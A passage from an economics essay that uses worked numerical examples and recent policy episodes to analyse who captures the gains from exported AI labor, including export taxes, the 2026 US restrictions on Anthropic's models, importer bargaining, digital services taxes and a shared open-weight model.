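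Competing AI exporters could plausibly meet the condition. Suppose they own enough chips for 60 tasks, and the chips are already paid for and cost nothing more to run. They sell 60 tasks at 40 and earn 2,400. Better software then lets the same chips do 90 tasks. The price falls to 10 and the exporters earn only 900, while buyers gain 2,250. A monopolist would avoid this loss by selling 50 tasks at 50 and leaving some chips idle. Three Cournot sellers would hold back less, selling 75 tasks in total at 25 and earning 1,875, which is still less than the 2,400 earned before the improvement.

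But some buyers are also in the exporting country. If two thirds of demand is domestic, which is roughly the US share of Anthropic's 2025 sales, domestic buyers gain 1,500, exactly offsetting the exporters' loss. A country that sold all its AI labor abroad would bear the whole loss.

Competition between two exporting countries makes it harder for either to stop expanding output. Suppose the United States and China each supply 30 tasks at a price of 40 and earn 1,200. If only the United States raises its output by a tenth, the price falls to 37, and the United States earns 1,221 while China earns 1,110. If China also expands by a tenth, the price falls to 34 and each earns 1,122. Each country earns more by expanding, whether or not the other does, but when both expand, both earn less than before.

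One country's growth can also hurt another exporter. *Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others* (2007) contrasts Bhagwati's case of a developing country that faces weak demand for its traditional exports with Paul Samuelson's later case of an industrialized country that loses because of its trading partner's policy. American AI exporters could similarly lose income if Chinese developers made near-equivalent models much more cheaply.

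Little evidence suggests that AI exporters are earning less as they sell more. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in 2026 despite its price cuts, though better models and new customers caused part of that growth. Revenue is more likely to fall for work whose volume is nearly fixed. Taxpayers file about the same number of returns whether each costs $10 or $1 to prepare, so developers that compete to prepare them will earn less as the price falls.

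### How oil importers adjusted after 1973

The oil shock of 1973–74 shows how much a seller's power can depend on the time buyers have to adjust. The OPEC states' income from a barrel rose from $1.99 before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 to more than $10 at the end of 1974, according to Time's *Faisal and Oil Driving Toward a New World Order*. The IAEA, the international nuclear energy agency, published estimates of what importers paid OPEC countries in oil taxes and royalties, in billions of constant 1973 dollars:

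| Importers | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| European Community | 9 | 33 |
| Japan | 4 | 16 |
| United States | 4 | 14 |
| Other industrial countries | 1.5 | 6 |
| Developing countries | 3 | 13 |
| Total | 21.5 | 82 |

Importers couldn't quickly replace their cars, furnaces and power plants, so they kept buying most of the oil and paid nearly four times as much. Developing countries were least able to adjust. Their oil bills rose by about $10 billion, more than all the official development aid they received, according to the record of a 1974 U.S. Senate hearing.

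Some of the money soon returned to oil-importing countries because OPEC countries spent much of their new income on imports. The industrial countries as a group moved from a current account deficit of about $8.5 billion in 1974 to a surplus of about $22 billion in 1975. Oil importers with less to sell had to borrow. OPEC's revenue nevertheless kept growing, from $23 billion in 1972 to $140 billion in 1977, according to Petroleum Economist's *OPEC and the post-war evolution of the oil industry, part 2*. It also reports that average growth in the OECD countries fell from 5 percent a year in the decade before the shock to 3 percent in the decade after, though oil was only one of the causes.

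The larger adjustment took about ten years and sped up after a second price shock in 1979. The United States set fuel economy standards in 1975, and new cars there used roughly half as much fuel per mile by the mid-1980s. Power companies switched from oil to coal and nuclear energy. High prices also made it profitable to produce oil in Alaska and the North Sea. By 1985 OPEC was selling about half as much oil as in 1979, and in 1986 the price collapsed.

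Fuel taxes moved some of the income back to importing states. A tax raises the price drivers pay, so they buy less, and exporters with market power have to absorb part of the tax. A monopolist facing linear demand absorbs half. Importing states could also capture a later fall in the oil price by raising taxes. Denmark raised its energy taxes when oil became cheap in the mid-1980s, so its treasury received money that had previously gone to exporters.

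Buyers of AI labor can usually adjust much faster than drivers could. A company can move routine work to another model within weeks or months, while a country needs a decade or more to replace most of its cars. But retraining experienced workers or building a chip factory takes years, so high AI prices could last if every available model depended on the same scarce chips.

### China's rare-earth restrictions

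Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, catalysts and electronics. In 2010 China produced more than 90 percent of the world's supply and cut its export quota by about 40 percent. Shipments to Japan also stalled that autumn, during a dispute over a collision between a Chinese fishing boat and Japanese coast guard vessels. By mid-2011, the prices of several rare earths outside China had risen more than tenfold.

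Buyers responded within months. Oil refineries used catalysts with less lanthanum, and magnet makers used less dysprosium. Companies also drew down their stocks, and smugglers moved metal out of China. Prices had lost most of their gains by the end of 2012, before new mines in the United States and Australia had added much to supply.

Market forces brought relief before the legal case did. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization in 2012. A panel ruled against China's export quotas and duties in March 2014, and China lost its appeal that August. It ended the quotas at the start of 2015.

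The fall in prices also damaged the new suppliers. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, filed for bankruptcy in 2015, and China kept most of the world's refining capacity. Buyers who stop supporting new suppliers after a brief shortage can therefore end up almost as dependent as before. An importing economy that funded its own AI developer during a price spike would face the same problem when foreign prices fell.

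### Where the comparison with commodities fails

Holding back supply to raise the price is more expensive for an AI developer than for an oil exporter, unless the developer can use the spare chips to train its next model. An exporter that leaves oil in the ground can sell it later, perhaps at a higher price. Using an AI model doesn't deplete it, so a developer that leaves chips idle has nothing extra to sell later, and its model becomes less valuable as rivals improve.

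Rivals can also copy much of what makes a model useful, which they can't do with an oil field. They can train on its outputs, learn from published research or release open-weight models of similar quality. An importer that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely, whereas its oil reserves run out as it uses them.

Even if running a model cost nothing, AI prices could not stay at zero for long, because developers must recover their training costs. Oil fields and mines also need large investments, but a mine produces the same metal for years, while an AI model must soon be replaced.

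Computing capacity is the part of the AI industry most like a commodity. Chip factories, data centers and power plants take years to build, so a sudden rise in demand mostly raises the price at first. Much of this capacity also lasts long enough to cause a glut if demand then falls short of expectations.

When capacity is scarce, how much of a cost saving reaches buyers depends on which cost falls. In the earlier shortage, there were chips for only 45 tasks and the price was 55. If cheaper electricity lowers the running cost from 10 to 5, the price stays at 55 because the same chips still do 45 tasks, and the saving goes to whoever controls the chips. If better software lets each chip do a third more work, supply rises to 60 tasks and the price falls to 40. Importing economies therefore gain much more from software that saves scarce chips than from cheaper power, at least until new factories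 end the shortage.

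## How the exporting state can take a share or cut off supply

Competition among developers can push the price of AI labor down to cost, but their home state can raise it again by taxing exports. In the earlier market with tasks of different value, competing developers sell foreigners 90 tasks at the cost of 10 each, and the buyers gain 4,050. If the state charges developers 45 for each task they sell abroad, the price rises to 55 and foreigners buy 45 tasks. The treasury collects 2,025, the same profit a monopolist would have earned, while the developers only cover their costs. The buyers' gain falls to 1,013.

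### The optimal export tax

Economists call this the optimal export tax, although it is optimal only for the exporting country. To find it, suppose the state raises the tax enough to increase the price by 1 percent. The treasury collects that extra 1 percent of the price on every task foreigners still buy. But purchases fall by ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of foreign demand, and the treasury loses the whole tax on each lost sale. The gain and the loss balance when

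tax/*P* = 1/ε.

At a price of 55, a 1 percent increase cuts purchases by 1.22 percent. The tax should therefore be 1/1.22 of the price, or 82 percent, which is 45. The next table shows how quickly the tax shrinks as buyers respond more strongly to price.

| Fall in foreign purchases when the price rises 1% | Tax as a share of the price | Price if a task costs 10 | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 80% | 50 | 40 |
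| 2% | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 4% | 25% | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 11.1 | 1.1 |

The relevant elasticity is that of demand for one country's AI labor, so it depends on what other countries offer. If an open-weight model from elsewhere does the same work at an effective cost of 30, the state can tax each task at no more than 20, which raises 1,400. Buyers also respond more strongly when they have years to adjust, so a tax set for this year's demand can be far too high for the exporter's long-term interest.

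The best export tax is smaller if developers already have market power. Three Cournot developers charge 32.5 without a tax, and a tax of 30 raises the price to 55. The treasury then gets 1,350 and the developers get 675. A monopolist already charges 55, so a tax would raise the price too far and reduce the exporting country's total earnings. In each case foreigners pay 55 and the exporting country earns 2,025. Competition among developers therefore protects importers only if the developers' home state does not itself raise the price to the monopoly level.

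Competition between states can protect importers too. If the United States and China exported identical AI labor and taxed it, either could win the other's customers by taxing slightly less, and both taxes would fall to zero. Export caps are more dangerous for importers. If each state capped its exports at 30 tasks, the price would be 40 and each exporting country would earn 900.

### The US government's share of chip sales

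The United States has already taken a share of export revenue from AI chips. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licenses. Nvidia told investors that month the government had not published a rule to put the deal into effect. The deal brought in little because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, the Nvidia chip it covered. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China if the government received 25 percent.

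In January 2026, the administration turned that share into a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States and then leave again. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and those bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing. The Constitution forbids taxes on articles exported from any state, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for license applications. The administration probably collected the money on the way in to avoid both prohibitions. The government couldn't tax AI labor this way because it never passes through a port.

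A revenue share costs foreign buyers little if the seller already charges a monopoly price. In the task example, a 25 percent share would raise a monopolist's price from 55 to only 56.7. The state would collect 614, and the seller's profit would fall from 2,025 to 1,408. If many developers sold at cost, the same share would raise the price from 10 to 13.3, and foreign buyers would pay the state's entire share. Nvidia's margins are high, so the chip deals probably cost Nvidia more than they cost its Chinese customers.

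The state can also take its share as a shareholder. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company, according to *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026). Other leading developers would make similar contributions to a public fund, possibly modeled on the one that shares Alaska's oil wealth with its residents. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking as much as 50 percent. A stake doesn't raise prices directly, since the price that maximizes a company's profit also maximizes the value of a 5 percent share of that profit. But a fund with shares in every leading developer would gain if they stopped undercutting each other, which would give the government a reason to tolerate higher prices.

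### Licensing chips and models

Licenses let a state limit exports without charging for them. If licenses allow only 45 tasks abroad, the price rises to 55 as it does under the tax, but the extra income goes to the companies that hold the licenses.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader framework that also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it gave eighteen close allies preferential access, almost completely barred countries under arms embargoes, and capped how much computing power all other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before most of it took effect, but kept the legal authority behind it.

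### The June 2026 restrictions

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5 was for a small group of partners that used it to find and fix security flaws. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

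The government did not publish its letter. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Amazon researchers had found it. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to such concerns. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source account that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that older models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software flaws. If so, the order denied foreigners little they couldn't get elsewhere.

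The administration's relationship with Anthropic was already hostile. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

On June 26 the government let a group of trusted US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both versions on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. International partners had to wait longer for Mythos.

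The government received no money in return, but it did receive commitments from Anthropic. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the license requirement cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic also promised early access to new models that matter for national security, staff for joint research and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government testing. Most of these commitments concern safety, but the computing power and staff time are also a payment in kind.

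Other developers came under pressure too. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Kahn describes the result as a licensing system, though officials denied it was one, and says they seemed to make up the rules as they went along.

### What the shutdown cost

American customers lost access along with foreign ones, so some of the losses fell on the exporting country itself. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task and usually could not claim compensation. No one seems to have estimated the total loss. Most users' losses were probably modest, because they could switch to Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.8. For example, if Fable saved a company $90 on a task and Opus saved it $80, the company lost $10.

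The damage to Anthropic's sales is hard to see. Its revenue rose by nearly half between the second quarter, when most of the shutdown took place, and the third, though it might have grown faster without the shutdown. FutureSearch, which forecasts company finances, lowered its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value to about $627 billion during the ban and raised it to about $720 billion afterward. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are forecasts, but they suggest that a short interruption mattered less than the risk of a longer one.

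The diplomatic effects were clearer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it days later. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a British member of Parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. Austria asked Brussels to explore bringing Anthropic to the EU, an idea that FW.MEDIA's *L’Autriche invite Bruxelles à explorer une implantation d’Anthropic dans l’Union européenne* (2026) calls bold and unlikely to succeed. The G7 countries discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced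 models.

There is much less evidence that customers changed suppliers. At a Paris conference the following week, executives from Siemens, Renault and Orange said they were using American, Chinese and European models together. 商傳媒's *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026) reports that Orange, a French telecom company, compared running a Chinese model on its own machines to buying a painting in China and taking it home, because no data goes back. But cost was another reason to diversify. Orange's managers expected to be "obsessed" with the cost of tokens by the end of the year, and Renault was changing its strategy because of that cost.

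The French developer Mistral used the shutdown as a selling point for models that customers can run themselves, but The Next Web gives no figures for new customers. US developers' closed models lost share on OpenRouter between January and July, but cheap Chinese models may have caused more of that decline than the shutdown did.

James Lewis, writing for the policy institute CEPA, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers and that only China can provide an alternative, but he offers no sales data. The executives' statements fit the more cautious conclusion that large companies want a second supplier ready but still use the first.

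### Hirschman on trade and power

A state that can interrupt trade can demand something other than money for continuing it. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains influence over a trading partner when a break in trade would hurt the partner more than the country itself. The partner will then make concessions to keep the trade going. The harm to the partner depends on how much it gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to find other suppliers or customers.

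Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for 1 to 2 percent of Germany's. Germany often paid more than the world price for the region's crops, which made its partners more dependent because no one else would pay as much.

By the same reasoning, a state that wants influence over AI importers may prefer low prices. The next table shows what each side in the task example would lose if trade stopped, assuming that the chips earn nothing extra when exports stop and that all income above cost goes to the exporting country.

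| Price of a task | Buyers' loss if they have no substitute | Buyers' loss with a substitute at 30 | Exporting country's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,050 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 20 | 3,200 | 750 | 800 |
| 30 | 2,450 | 0 | 1,400 |
| 55 | 1,013 | They would not buy at 55 | 2,025 |

If the state cut off supply when the price was 10, buyers without a substitute would lose 4,050 and the exporting country would lose nothing. The state could therefore demand concessions worth up to 4,050, such as support in a dispute with a rival or a promise not to tax its companies. As with an access fee, the state would take some or all of the buyers' gain without reducing how much AI they use. If the state takes more of the gain through a higher price, buyers have less to lose from a cutoff and the threat is weaker. At a price of 55, the exporting country would lose twice as much from a cutoff as the buyers would.

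Spending on AI is therefore a poor measure of dependence. Buyers spend 900 at a price of 10 and 2,475 at a price of 55, but they would lose four times as much from a cutoff at the lower price. A country can depend heavily on cheap AI labor that barely shows up in its trade statistics.

### Measuring unequal dependence

Hirschman thought a country depended less on a trading partner the better it could replace that partner, but his empirical work used trade flows as a proxy. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) calculates replacement directly. It uses 2022 data on purchases between industries in 80 economies to simulate cutting nearly all trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of economies. In the simulation, companies that lose a supplier turn to their other suppliers of the same input, and suppliers that lose a customer turn to their other customers. They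 can't replace all of the lost trade, so production falls. The paper measures power as the difference between the two countries' losses, each as a share of its own economy.

If trade between two partners broke off, one side would typically lose more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy. Only one pair in seven is close to balanced. The United States is the stronger side against all 79 partners, and China against all but one. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1 percent or less. The balance of trade explains almost none of this difference in losses. The size of the two economies matters much more, mainly because the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy.

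The relative size of the two economies can also reverse the comparison in the task example. At a price of 55, the exporting country loses 2,025 from a cutoff and the buyers lose 1,013. But if the exporting economy is ten times as large as the buyers', the buyers lose about five times as large a share of their economy as the exporter does. A large exporter can therefore charge a high price and still have the stronger threat.

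These estimates are weak evidence about AI labor. The data predate most of the trade in it, and the simulations cut off all trade between two countries. The simulations also cover only the short run, with fixed prices and existing suppliers. Losing access to AI might do less damage than losing all trade does in the model, or more if AI becomes part of most office work. But the results show that the two main AI exporters already have more power than almost all of their customers, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

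### How cutoffs weaken later threats

The risk of a cutoff gives buyers a reason to pay for a substitute they may never use. Suppose buyers pay 10 per task and see a 10 percent chance each year of losing access for the whole year. A substitute that costs 30 per task would reduce their loss in such a year from 4,050 to 1,600, so keeping it ready is worth up to 245 a year to them. At a 1 percent chance, it would be worth only about 25. A surprise order that makes another cutoff seem more likely can greatly increase what importers are willing to spend on alternatives, even if the order lasts less than three weeks.

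The substitute then permanently lowers the highest tax the exporting state can charge from 45 to 20 per task. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, made the same point about the June order. He told Nolan that unilateral control could increase US leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

When an exporter can cut off supply, importers may build their own alternatives, as happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put at tens of billions of dollars. Even close allies chose to duplicate GPS rather than rely on American assurances. But Galileo didn't begin service until 2016, so the United States kept its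 power for many years after others decided to build alternatives.

Software can spread faster than satellites. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the methods spread through academic papers and open-source programs, and the government had dropped most of the rules by 2000. Open-weight models can spread the same way, though users still need chips to run them. Controls on chips have lasted longer, but Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined them. According to Brookings, China has responded to the controls by trying to build nearly every part of its chip supply chain at home.

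Chinese models protect importers from American cutoffs only while China keeps releasing them. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models too, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Importers could keep running the versions they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind with each new release.

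## What importing countries can do to keep more of the gains

An importing country can pay less for AI labor if it improves its alternative to a deal. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 how each side's alternative could determine the outcome of a negotiation.

Suppose a country negotiates with the only frontier developer on behalf of all its firms. The developer will do the 90 tasks worth buying at its cost of 10 each, and the country will pay a yearly access fee. The deal creates a gain of 4,050, and the fee decides who gets it. Nash's solution, the basis of Levy Yeyati's pricing rule, maximizes the product of what each side gains beyond its alternative. If the importer would gain *b* without a deal and the developer would gain *d*, each side gets that amount plus half of the rest:

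importer's gain = *b* + ½ × (4,050 − *b* − *d*).

| Importer's alternative | Developer's alternative | Access fee | Importer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| Open-weight model at an effective cost of 30 | None | 800 | 3,250 |
| Open-weight model at 20 | None | 425 | 3,625 |
| Open-weight model at 30 | Other customers, worth 1,000 | 1,300 | 2,750 |

In the second row, the country could gain 2,450 by using the open-weight model, so only 1,600 is left to bargain over. It keeps 80 percent of the total without ever using the open-weight model. Importers do worse when chips are scarce, as in the last row, because the developer can sell the same computing power to someone else.

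In other models of bargaining, the importer gets less. If the country can use its alternative only by ending the talks for good, the threat to leave guarantees it 2,450 but may get it nothing more. That is still more than the 2,025 it would get with no alternative.

Alternatives don't have to be as good as the original. *AI and sovereignty* (Allas, 2026) lists near-substitutes, other production methods, older technology and rebuilding from scratch as options. It cites a McKinsey estimate that other supplier countries exist for three quarters of the trade concentrated in a few suppliers. It also compares domestic capability to insurance that is useful even if the feared event never happens, because it brings skills and bargaining power.

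### Buying as a group

Most countries that import AI labor don't negotiate, because their firms buy at list prices. A small country that asks for a discount may be refused, since the developer might have to offer everyone the same discount.

Suppose ten equal countries buy from one developer at 55 and have no substitute. If one refuses to pay more than 40, the developer earns more by losing that customer and selling to the other nine at 55 (1,823) than by cutting the price to 40 for all ten (1,800). If two refuse, the developer does better by cutting the price, because the remaining eight would bring in only 1,620 at 55. It would take four countries to get the price down to 30, and seven to get it down to 20.

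Countries that negotiate as a group must actually refuse to buy, because if their firms keep buying separately, the group has no more power than its members had alone. But each country gives up a gain of 101 for every year it refuses to buy at a price of 55. The developer could also secretly offer one member a price of 30, which is better for that member than the 40 the group is asking for.

The European Union's purchases of Covid-19 vaccines show how countries can commit to negotiating as a group. From 2020 the European Commission negotiated for all member states, which agreed not to hold separate talks with the same makers. AstraZeneca charged the EU €1.78 a dose, according to prices a Belgian official accidentally published that December. South Africa later paid more than twice as much for the same vaccine. However, deliveries to the EU fell far short in early 2021. When supply is limited,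 a buyer may need to bargain over delivery as well as price.

Governments would find it harder to do this with AI labor, because private firms do much of the buying. A government can commit its own ministries, schools and hospitals to refuse a bad deal, but it can't easily stop an accounting firm from taking one.

### When the foreign seller pays the tax

An importing country can also tax AI purchases, but local buyers may end up paying the tax. The next table shows the effect of a tax of 10 per task.

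| Sellers | Price before the tax | Price after | Buyers' loss | Tax revenue | Country's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, selling at cost | 10 | 20 | 850 | 800 | −50 |
| Three (Cournot) | 32.5 | 40 | 478 | 600 | +122 |
| One | 55 | 60 | 213 | 400 | +187 |
| One, with an untaxed substitute at 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 700 | +700 |

Sellers that only cover their costs have no rent to tax, so they must pass the whole tax on to buyers. A monopolist absorbs half of it. In the last row, the seller absorbs the whole tax because its customers would switch to the substitute if it raised the price. If the tax also covered the substitute, the price would rise to 40 and buyers would pay the whole tax. A country with a good substitute should therefore tax only the AI that earns rent.

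Governments have mostly used digital services taxes, which take a few percent of large companies' local revenue. Britain's 2 percent tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so a similar tax on AI labor would need new rules. Google responded to the British tax by adding a 2 percent fee to advertisers' bills. This suggests that buyers bear the tax but doesn't prove it, because Google auctions its ads and advertisers may bid less to offset the fee.

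The bigger risk is American retaliation. On June 26, 2026, President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on US companies, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026). He said the tariff would override existing trade deals. A country that buys $1 billion of AI labor a year would raise about $30 million from a 3 percent tax, while the tariff would apply to all the goods it sells to the United States.

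The threat may be hard to carry out at once. *签了协议也没用* (龙, 2026) reports that White House officials planned to rely on Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which requires an investigation first. But investigations can move quickly. *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (Covington, 2026), a law firm's summary from August, says the administration decided one case within 82 days. The summary lists no tariff in force over a digital services tax alone, but it includes a 25 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods, which took effect in July after an investigation that covered digital trade, payment services and several other complaints.

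Pressure has already changed some countries' policies. Canada dropped its 3 percent digital services tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks going, and Pakistan suspended a 5 percent tax the next month, according to Global Trade Alert. India had removed its 6 percent levy on online advertising earlier, in April. The European Commission promised to respond swiftly to any new tariff, but an EU-wide tax would need the support of all 27 members.

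The United States says these taxes discriminate against its companies. Cipollini (2025) thinks they may break world trade rules on services, but points out that the United States has weakened the institution that would decide whether they do.

A general tax on company profits is less likely to provoke retaliation. If an accounting firm saves 45 per task by using AI, a 25 percent profit tax collects about 11 of that without raising the price of AI. But it can't tax the developer's markup, and if competition forces the firm to pass its savings on to clients, there is little profit to tax.

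### Price caps and competition law

A price cap can hold down the price when buyers have no substitute. If a government caps the lone developer's price at 30, buyers gain 2,450 instead of 1,013, provided the developer keeps selling.

The government would have to regulate more than one price. As Athey and Scott Morton's model showed, a developer can respond to a cap on usage fees by raising its access fee. It can also offer a weaker model, use more tokens per task, slow the service down or tighten usage limits. A regulator would therefore need to define the work, test its quality and keep up with new models every few months.

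Whether the developer would withdraw depends on what other countries do. Suppose one of the ten countries in the earlier example imposes a cap of 30. The developer's yearly profit there falls from 203 to 140, so it would rather stay. But if the other nine were sure to copy the cap, staying would cost the developer 625, and it would do better to withdraw from the first country to warn the others. It would also withdraw if other customers would pay more than 30 for the same chips.

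The United States might respond as it did in its dispute with Germany over patented medicines. In June 2026 it opened an investigation into Germany's "persistent underpayment" for new drugs while Germany was considering further cuts. Germany approved the cuts in July anyway, and the two governments were negotiating in August, according to Covington.

Competition law usually works by removing what keeps prices high, rather than by setting prices. Suppose a firm's cost of switching to an equally good rival falls from 15 to 5 per task. If the rival charges 10, the current supplier must lower its price from 25 to 15 to keep the firm's business, and buyers gain 800 a year. Regulators could lower switching costs by requiring suppliers to let customers take their records and agents' settings with them, or by stopping software companies from favoring their own AI. These measures do little when there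 is no good rival to switch to, and they can take years, as the British cloud investigation shows.

Suppliers can threaten to withdraw here too. In 2024 Apple delayed new AI features for iPhones in the European Union and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large digital platforms. The US government has also threatened to retaliate against European companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the US Trade Representative named SAP and Mistral AI among the firms that could face fees or restrictions. The EU could therefore hurt Mistral, its main AI developer, by regulating American ones.

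It is unclear whether the latest dispute has led to a US investigation into European technology rules. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026), a July statement from an American think tank that favors retaliation, says Trump had announced one. In August, Covington wrote only that an investigation might follow.

### A shared open-weight model

Garicano and Saa-Requejo want middle powers, the larger or richer countries without a frontier developer, to fund an open-weight model together and keep it "one or two tiers behind the frontier". Its main purpose is to limit what frontier developers can charge. It would also be a fallback if the United States rationed access or one developer locked in the market.

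In the task example with a single developer and no other substitute, a shared model with an effective cost of 30 lowers the price from 55 to 30. Buyers gain 1,437 a year, which is the most they should pay for it. But if a Chinese open-weight model already does the work at 30, the shared model adds nothing while the Chinese one remains available. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that the Chinese model is unavailable, and the next-best substitute costs 50, the shared model is worth about 240 a year.

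Garicano and Saa-Requejo call the project "probably affordable" but don't give a budget. They note that private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and only $12.4 billion in China, whose developers still stayed fairly close to their American rivals. For comparison, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a true frontier model would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. In an interview with Reed (2026), he says it would need some three million of Nvidia's advanced chips. He expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

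Staying behind the frontier is cheaper, but the cost still grows. If frontier training costs keep rising 2.4-fold a year, matching what leading developers spent a year earlier takes 42 percent of their current budget. A model only one year behind may cost less than that, because the same money buys more each year as methods improve. But to keep the gap from widening, the coalition would also have to multiply its spending by about 2.4 every year, so a project with a fixed budget would soon stop limiting prices.

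The reader who told Garicano and Saa-Requejo that Chinese open models were falling behind no longer favors a public effort to compete at the frontier and would instead build more computing capacity in Europe. Leicht also doubts that close followers can keep up, because the leaders are getting much more computing power and Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open releases. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, finds that open models have repeatedly caught up within months, but predicts that whether they keep doing so will depend on whether leading developers can prevent copying.

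A shared model that falls behind loses its value gradually. If its mistakes raise the effective cost of a task from 30 to 40, it still keeps the price well below 55. This limit on the price should last longest for routine work. In cyberdefense, a model may be useless if an attacker has a better one.

Another reader objected that if models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, Europe should support the companies that use them and let model developers bear the losses. That would save money as long as developers keep competing. The shared model is worth paying for only if there is a serious chance they will stop. A country that refuses to pay would still benefit from the lower price, so each country has a reason to let the others fund it.

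### Leverage in the chip supply chain

Some importers supply products that AI exporters can't easily replace. ASML in the Netherlands makes machines for printing chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips, South Korea makes most high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies chemicals and silicon wafers. A country can use such a product to make a breakdown in negotiations more harmful to the other side.

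Suppose the importer in the second row of the bargaining table also makes a chip component. If it stopped selling the component, the exporting country would lose 1,000 and the importer would lose 400. In Nash's solution, the access fee falls from 800 to 500. The importer gains 300, half the difference between the two losses.

The United States can use the same method. If it threatened tariffs that would cost the importer 2,000 and the United States 500, the importer would lose 750 in the negotiation, more than twice what it had gained from its component. Leicht warns that Washington could respond by imposing unrelated tariffs or withholding intelligence. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on American military protection, so they are unlikely to cut off supplies in a dispute over AI prices.

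Timing also favors the AI exporter. A developer can shut off a model within hours, but if ASML stopped selling new machines, existing chip factories would keep running. American law also covers some foreign-made chipmaking equipment that uses US technology, which limits the Netherlands' control over who gets it.

A threat can lose its value once a country carries it out. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which then built up its own supply (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls such leverage a "depreciating asset" that a country may be able to use only once.

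guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, suggests that allies pool these products to bargain for frontier access before they attempt a model of their own. That would make it harder for the United States to pressure them one at a time. But the members would want different things, and each could get a better deal by leaving the group.

### Leicht's case for joining the United States

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that middle powers should use their supply-chain strengths to become valuable partners. Under his preferred strategy, the United States builds frontier models while its allies provide chipmaking equipment, advanced manufacturing and data centers. He argues that a country trying to be self-sufficient would keep falling further behind.

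Leicht's argument starts with rules that make government agencies buy domestic AI. If the domestic models are worse, firms that have to use them become less competitive, so the government must protect those firms too. After some years, opening the market again would be very painful. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later competed abroad, but they were growing faster than the countries around them. Leicht doubts that today's aging middle powers could do the same.

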